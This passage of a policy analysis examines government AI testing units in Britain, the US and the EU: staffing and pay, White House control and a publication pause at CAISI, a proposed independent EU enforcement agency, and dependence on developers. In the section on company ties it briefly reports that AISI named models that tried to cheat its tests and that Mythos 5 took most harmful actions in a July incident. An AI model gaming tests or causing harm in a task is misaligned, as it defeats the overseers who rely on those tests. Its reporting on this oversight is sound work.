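Ilott moved to a higher post in the ministry, Irving to a nonprofit and Leung to an advisory role. None of them left for an AI company, but three well-known people are a poor guide to what other technical staff do. A young engineer who has spent two years learning to attack frontier models' safeguards is an obvious recruit for a developer, and such moves rarely make the news. AISI could show whether its technical staff are leaving for AI companies by publishing how many leave each year and what kind of employer they join.

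ABC News reports that staff have left the US centre but does not say how many. The centre's last director resigned after a few months and has not been permanently replaced, so the head of NIST also runs the centre for now.

### Pay and the other obstacles

AISI's growth is the best evidence that low pay does not prevent a government from hiring AI specialists. It built a team of over 100 technical staff, including people from OpenAI and DeepMind, without raising salaries. This shows that enough people will accept the pay, but not how many saw the salary and never applied. Those people may include some of the most experienced specialists.

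People who take a pay cut usually want something else in return. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving argued that coordination was important and "under-resourced". AISI also offers applicants access to several frontier models before release, plenty of computing power and the freedom to publish. Early access depends on the developers, so an interruption like the one in September 2026 could hurt recruitment as well as testing.

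Security clearance rules exclude some candidates regardless of salary. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas. But the two middle levels of British vetting usually require at least two years' recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. The job in the 2025 notice required one of the middle levels and a willingness to apply for the highest. An engineer who hasn't lived in the UK recently could therefore get a visa for a job at AISI but be ineligible for posts that need clearance, which are likely to include those involving tests that rely on classified knowledge.

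Location also limits the pool of candidates. AISI's staff can work in London or in government offices in six other British cities, with occasional remote work abroad, while many of the leading AI companies are in the San Francisco area. A higher salary might not have prevented Irving's departure, for example.

These obstacles overlap, and higher pay can offset some of them. A specialist who must move to London for a two-year contract will reasonably want more pay than one with a permanent job near home. If AISI cannot offer more, it could lengthen the contract or speed up vetting, which may well cost less. The ministry has set up a team to find AI specialists for government, but DSIT (2026) still lists a failure to build enough digital skills among its main risks.

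The number of posts may also limit hiring. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised eight openings, at least four of which were general invitations to express interest. By November its careers page listed no open technical roles. An organisation that could not find engineers would normally be advertising unfilled vacancies, although AISI may have been waiting to plan how to spend the extra £120 million. If it now advertises dozens of technical posts at the 2024 rates and fills them within a few months, the argument that pay is the main obstacle will look much weaker.

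## Political control and ties to companies

Technical units depend on politicians, on companies and sometimes on foreign governments. Politicians control the units' budgets and choose their managers, directly or through people they appoint. Companies supply the models and much of the data. A foreign government can interfere with that supply, as the White House did in September 2026 when it asked American developers to hold back new models from AISI.

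The four best-known units all sit inside the government they serve, and none is an independent regulator like Ofcom.

| Unit | Who chooses its head | Who could stop a report | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Commerce Department, though the White House has reportedly intervened | Commerce Department or White House | No law of its own |
| AISI | Its parent ministry, DSIT | The same ministry | No law of its own |
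| ECAT | European Commission | European Commission | The DSA gives its powers to the Commission, not to ECAT |
| PEReN | French government | The ministers it answers to | A government decree, plus a law on data collection |

The third column reflects who is in charge of each unit. It does not mean that anyone there has blocked a report. The best-documented dispute over publication is in the United States.

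### Two departures from the US centre

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI, and replaced him within days. Accounts differ on whether he had started the job. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department picked someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed him four days into the job. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic.

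Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk.

A former Anthropic employee who tests Anthropic's models has a conflict of interest. The usual remedy is to keep that person out of decisions about the company, which would have been awkward but possible for a director. If the Post's account is right, the White House instead removed Burns from the job once it learned he had worked at Anthropic. Other specialists may conclude that a government job depends on whether their last employer is in favour with the government.

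Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during President Trump's first term, resigned in July after about three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would lead CAISI temporarily. Khanna (2026), a letter from the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, calls Fall's departure a resignation in one place and an ouster by the White House in another. The Commerce Department confirmed only the resignation.

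### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the president's 2 June executive order on frontier models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the pause. CAISI would continue to test models and work with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story.

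The Journal linked the order to fears that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Those fears are a good reason to withhold some details, such as the steps a model took to break into a system, but a weaker reason to withhold every result. AISI, for example, publishes how well models do on its most dangerous test questions while keeping the questions secret.

CAISI nevertheless published again five weeks later, when it released its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July, having finished it on 8 July. Later that month, it and AISI published the first results on Kimi K3, and in November CAISI issued its draft guide on measuring uplift. Yet ABC News wrote on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

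The most likely explanation is that the pause covered only or mainly American models. President Trump directed CAISI in his AI Action Plan to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and a report on GLM-5.2 reveals nothing about an American company's unreleased product. Officials may instead have made exceptions for the two reports on Chinese models, or relaxed the pause after a few weeks. They have not given a public explanation.

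A ban on reports about American models would be hard to notice from outside, because CAISI had published so few such reports. It could still mislead readers. Suppose CAISI tested ten American and ten Chinese models, found a serious flaw in four of each, and published only the Chinese results. Every report would be accurate, but readers would know of four flawed Chinese models and no American ones. CAISI's comparisons partly avoid this problem because they include scores for American models, but only released ones.

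Khanna complained more narrowly that CAISI no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 report supports him. CAISI lists the report's scope as capabilities, security and safeguards, whereas in its 2025 reports on DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking it also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. The reports don't show whether the staff stopped running those tests or only stopped publishing the results. Under the Action Plan, CAISI was to publish them "as appropriate", which left the decision to officials.

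### Questions from both parties

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, had raised the matter of the missing reports by late June, before the August date that ABC News gives for Congress's questions about them. In a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, he asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He supported a larger role for the National Security Agency in testing models. He also argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

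Five Democrats in the U.S. Senate wrote to six senior officials on 3 August 2026, mainly about the order that had made Anthropic disable two models in June. The government had cited an undisclosed security concern, which it later described as a narrow jailbreak finding, and lifted the restrictions after 18 days. The senators asked which agencies judge a model's risk, what role CAISI has, whether independent experts can take part in the tests, and how a company can challenge a decision. They also warned that customers who cannot rely on American models may switch to Chinese ones.

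Ten days later Khanna asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick to justify the changes of director and the blocked reports. He also asked why CAISI had removed material about its testing agreements from its website. Transformer reports that in May the department took down, without explanation, the material describing the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

Letters like these can embarrass an administration but do not oblige it to reply. Congress can compel answers with a subpoena, but a minority member like Khanna cannot issue one alone.

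### Closer to the White House

In October Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from CAISSI, as the centre was by then called, to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited to help manage the centre about six months earlier. In November, two former officials told ABC News that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts may describe the same arrangement, but they come from different anonymous sources, one inside the White House and two who had left government. The general move towards White House control is therefore fairly well established, though the details remain uncertain.

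A serious argument for the move is that examiners who report to the White House might at least be heard before the next decision like the June order. The centre's formal independence had not given it much influence. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the order, and Fall was briefed on what the model could do, but this apparently had little effect on the decision. The outcome depended more on a contest among people close to the president, including the treasury secretary and the chief of staff. A White House official told The Information that the change was needed because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

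Some people also told ABC News that closeness to the White House might bring the centre more money. Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funds at about $15 million, counting its regular budget and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. However, Congress decides the regular budget, so the White House can ask for more but cannot promise it.

Officials could soften or suppress findings that inconvenience the president or the technology industry. That risk is hard to dismiss because Cairncross would supervise the examiners whose reports he had reportedly helped to stop. An informal arrangement makes this worse, since there may be no record of who removed a finding between a draft and a decision.

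Britain's experience suggests that examiners can be close to political leaders and still publish critical findings. Jade Leung advised the prime minister on AI while she was AISI's chief technology officer, and according to Transformer, AISI has more influence across its government than CAISI has across its own. AISI published critical findings about leading models throughout 2026, but it did so because ministers allowed it to, and a future government could withdraw that permission.

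### What a law could protect

CAISI's duties come from executive branch instructions, so the administration can change them without a vote in Congress. In February 2026, two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a bill to establish the centre by law. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would require NIST to set up the centre within 90 days and list its functions, including testing methods and security guidance. The centre would work with "publicly available or voluntarily provided information", so developers could still refuse to hand over a model.

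The House bill that a committee advanced in June would also write the centre into law. Transformer reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year, the most that House rules allowed, and order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. A more ambitious draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre from the Commerce Department to the Energy, State or Defense Department, because Commerce's job of promoting business can conflict with finding faults in American products.

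These bills would make the centre harder to abolish or ignore, but they would do less to prevent disputes like those of 2026. An administration could still replace the director after four days or withhold a report. To prevent that, Congress would have to restrict the reasons for dismissal or set a deadline for publishing results, with exceptions for secret material. A deadline would probably be easier to defend in court, since recent Supreme Court rulings have made it harder for Congress to protect officials from dismissal by the president.

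### US pressure on the European Commission

ECAT's staff work for the European Commission, which enforces the DSA but also negotiates trade agreements and proposes laws. Mariniello (2026) argues in *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* that the Commission has become a political body and that this could distort its enforcement. It might go easy on American companies to avoid retaliation from Washington, or punish them too harshly in the belief that this would help European rivals.

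There is strong evidence of US pressure on the Commission. In November 2025 the United States demanded concessions on digital regulation in return for lower steel tariffs, which Commission Vice-President Teresa Ribera called blackmail. A month later it imposed visa restrictions on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the DSA. The Commission has given way before, suspending work on a digital tax in 2021 and, in 2024, dropping rules that would have kept some cloud services out of reach of foreign law.

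There is much less evidence that pressure has changed a DSA case. Mariniello accepts that there was no evidence by March 2026 that the Commission had enforced the law incorrectly, but points out that a failure to act leaves little evidence. One possible example is X's risk assessment of August 2025, which did not mention that people might use its chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of minors. The Commission had the assessment for months before such images spread on X in early 2026. Its apparent failure to act could reflect politics, a shortage of staff or an oversight.

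Mariniello also cites T. Lambert's 2019 study of American banks, which found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to take action against banks that lobbied them. This gives reason to worry that companies can influence regulators, although banks that lobby may differ from other banks in ways that also affect enforcement.

The evidence for bias against foreign companies is weaker still. Mariniello found that the phrase "protect European" appeared in Commission documents on digital policy four times a year in 2000–2019 and 48 times a year in 2020–2025. But the phrase could just as easily refer to protecting European children as European companies.

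By early November 2026, the Commission had imposed €870 million in fines under the DSA, €750 million of it on two Chinese shopping sites and €120 million on an American company, X. That would fit a Commission wary of the US government, but three fines for different offences are far too few to show a pattern, and the Commission also reached preliminary findings against Meta that year.

The Commission decides which cases to open and when to finish them, so ECAT's examiners can do sound work without knowing whether it will lead to anything. Because the Commission does not discuss open investigations, outsiders cannot tell whether a case is slow due to weak evidence, too few staff or trade politics.

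### A separate EU agency

Mariniello proposes moving DSA enforcement to a new agency built from the Commission's DSA team and ECAT. The agency would inspect platforms, decide whether they had broken the law and impose fines. The Commission would still decide which services count as very large platforms and make the final decisions on general principles.

The proposed agency would be modelled on the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority, whose head can be removed only for serious misconduct or incapacity. Fees from the supervised companies would help protect the agency's budget, and companies could appeal to the EU's top court. The money laundering authority expects to employ about 400 people to supervise 40 financial groups. At the same ratio of ten per group, supervising 21 large platforms and search engines would take 210 people, and Mariniello estimates 200 to 250. The Commission had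 planned to have 200 people working on the DSA by the end of 2025, so the agency would not need many more than that.

A simple game shows why independence might help against threats. Suppose the EU gains 3 points and the United States loses 2 if the EU enforces the law, while in a trade war the EU loses 5 and the United States loses 4.

| What happens | Result for the EU | Result for the US |
|---|---|---|
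| EU enforces, US does not retaliate | 3 | −2 |
| EU enforces, US retaliates | 3 − 5 = −2 | −2 − 4 = −6 |
| EU does not enforce, US does not retaliate | 0 | 0 |

If the Commission believes that Washington will retaliate, it expects a payoff of −2 from going ahead and 0 from dropping the case, so it drops the case. An agency with no power to trade enforcement for lower tariffs would go ahead anyway. The United States would then do better not to retaliate, because its payoff would be −2 rather than −6. Mariniello sees an example in Britain, where the US State Department threatened retaliation in January 2026 over Ofcom's investigation of X, although ministers do not control Ofcom's investigations.

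One weakness in the argument is that Washington might also retaliate against an independent agency's decisions, which would leave the EU with −2. The threat works against the Commission because Washington seems willing to hurt itself to carry it out, and if it really is willing, the agency's independence might not stop it. Mariniello replies that such a policy would become untenable over time, which may be true, but exporters would still suffer in the meantime. Washington could also demand that the EU change the law itself, and no agency could prevent that.

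Research on existing regulators gives the proposal some support. Koop and Hanretty (2018) studied competition authorities in 30 countries and found that those with more formal independence had better reputations for the quality of their work. Other studies that Mariniello cites found that this benefit disappears when governments keep control in practice. A new agency's rules on appointments and funding would therefore matter more than its name.

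The main legal objection comes from Meroni, a 1958 case in which the EU's top court ruled that the executive cannot hand broad political choices to an outside body. The court relaxed this rule in 2014 and now allows an agency some discretion if clear criteria limit it and judges can review the agency's decisions. Testing a feed would easily qualify as technical work. Deciding whether TikTok's protective measures are "effective" is harder to classify, because the DSA does not say how large a reduction in risk is enough. Mariniello thinks the Commission's guidelines are gradually narrowing the discretion this leaves.

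A separate agency might also have less say when the Commission drafts new rules, even though the people who enforce a law often know best how to improve it. Mariniello would therefore leave the AI Act with the Commission for now, while the rules on AI are still changing quickly. The EU would also have to amend the DSA, and setting up the agency would then take three or four years. National governments have been reluctant to create independent EU enforcers, although ministers from 13 countries had a single digital regulator on their agenda in autumn 2025.

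### Whether dependence on companies softens findings

Examiners protected from politicians could still depend on the companies they test. AISI does not seek to impose requirements on developers and relies on their consent, so if it offends a company, it may lose early access to that company's next model.

Many of the examiners also come from the companies. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, where Geoffrey Irving of AISI had also worked. Testing frontier models well would be hard without such people, because few others know how developers build them. But they may have friends at the company they are testing, own shares in it or hope to work there again. Governments can make staff sell their shares and can keep new hires away from their old employer's models for a year or two, but hopes of a future job are much harder to regulate.

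Some of AISI's publications look cautious. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* did not name the models whose safeguards it had beaten. It published the results of its joint 2024 tests only after the companies had released the models, and it has never publicly named a model that it thought a company should have held back. AISI may be cautious because it fears losing access, but it may also want to avoid helping attackers or have promised to keep commercial secrets.

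Other publications suggest that the institute is not timid. In 2026 AISI named the models that had tried to cheat in its tests, attributed most of the harmful actions in the July incident to Anthropic's Mythos 5, and criticised GPT-6 Astra's conduct in simulations. These findings all did the companies at least some harm, because they depend on their reputations for safety.

Anthropic left AISI out of its tests of Mythos 5.1 only weeks after the incident report. Despite the timing, the White House's request to developers is a better explanation than punishment, and Anthropic and AISI both published analyses of the incident in October.

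The companies' documents also suggest that AISI's staff look for real faults. Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered, and none from CAISI. This evidence is imperfect because the companies chose what to include and CAISI may have shared classified findings. A year earlier, OpenAI had credited CAISI with finding two flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

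AISI's dependence on developers for access does not seem to have stopped it from publishing unwelcome results, but may have affected how soon they appeared and how much detail they contained. Outsiders could judge this better if AISI stated in each report whether the developer had seen a draft, what changes it had requested and which of them AISI had made.

Companies can also gain from a friendly examiner. OpenAI publicly called for more support for CAISI in 2026. It may value the centre's work, but a developer could also prefer voluntary testing to a regulator that can block its products.

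### A clearinghouse for auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes another way to separate examiners from the companies they examine. Developers now test their own models or choose who tests them. Under the proposal, a federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors, collect fees from developers that opted in, and assign auditors to their models. Caroline Siegel Singh, who co-wrote the proposal, told ABC News that she hoped nonpartisan experts would make policy on AI.

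Assigning auditors would remove their incentive to win business by being lenient. The same incentive affects the DSA's audits, in which platforms choose and pay the firms that assess them. Suppose five auditors would find a serious fault in 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80% of models. A developer that could choose would pick the first and face a 20% chance of a serious fault being found. If the clearinghouse chose at random, the chance would average 50%. Accreditation could also exclude the worst firms.

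The proposal reflects doubts about whether American agencies can stay neutral. It argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened agencies' independence and expertise, so private auditors should do the technical work under government oversight. An administration could not easily rewrite the findings of a dozen private firms, but if it controlled the clearinghouse, it could withdraw accreditation from an auditor whose results it disliked, or send that auditor only minor models.

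Voluntary membership is another weakness. A developer that expected a poor result could decline to join, just as it can now decline to give CAISI a model. The clearinghouse would have more leverage if insurers or large customers, including the government, refused to deal with developers that had not joined.
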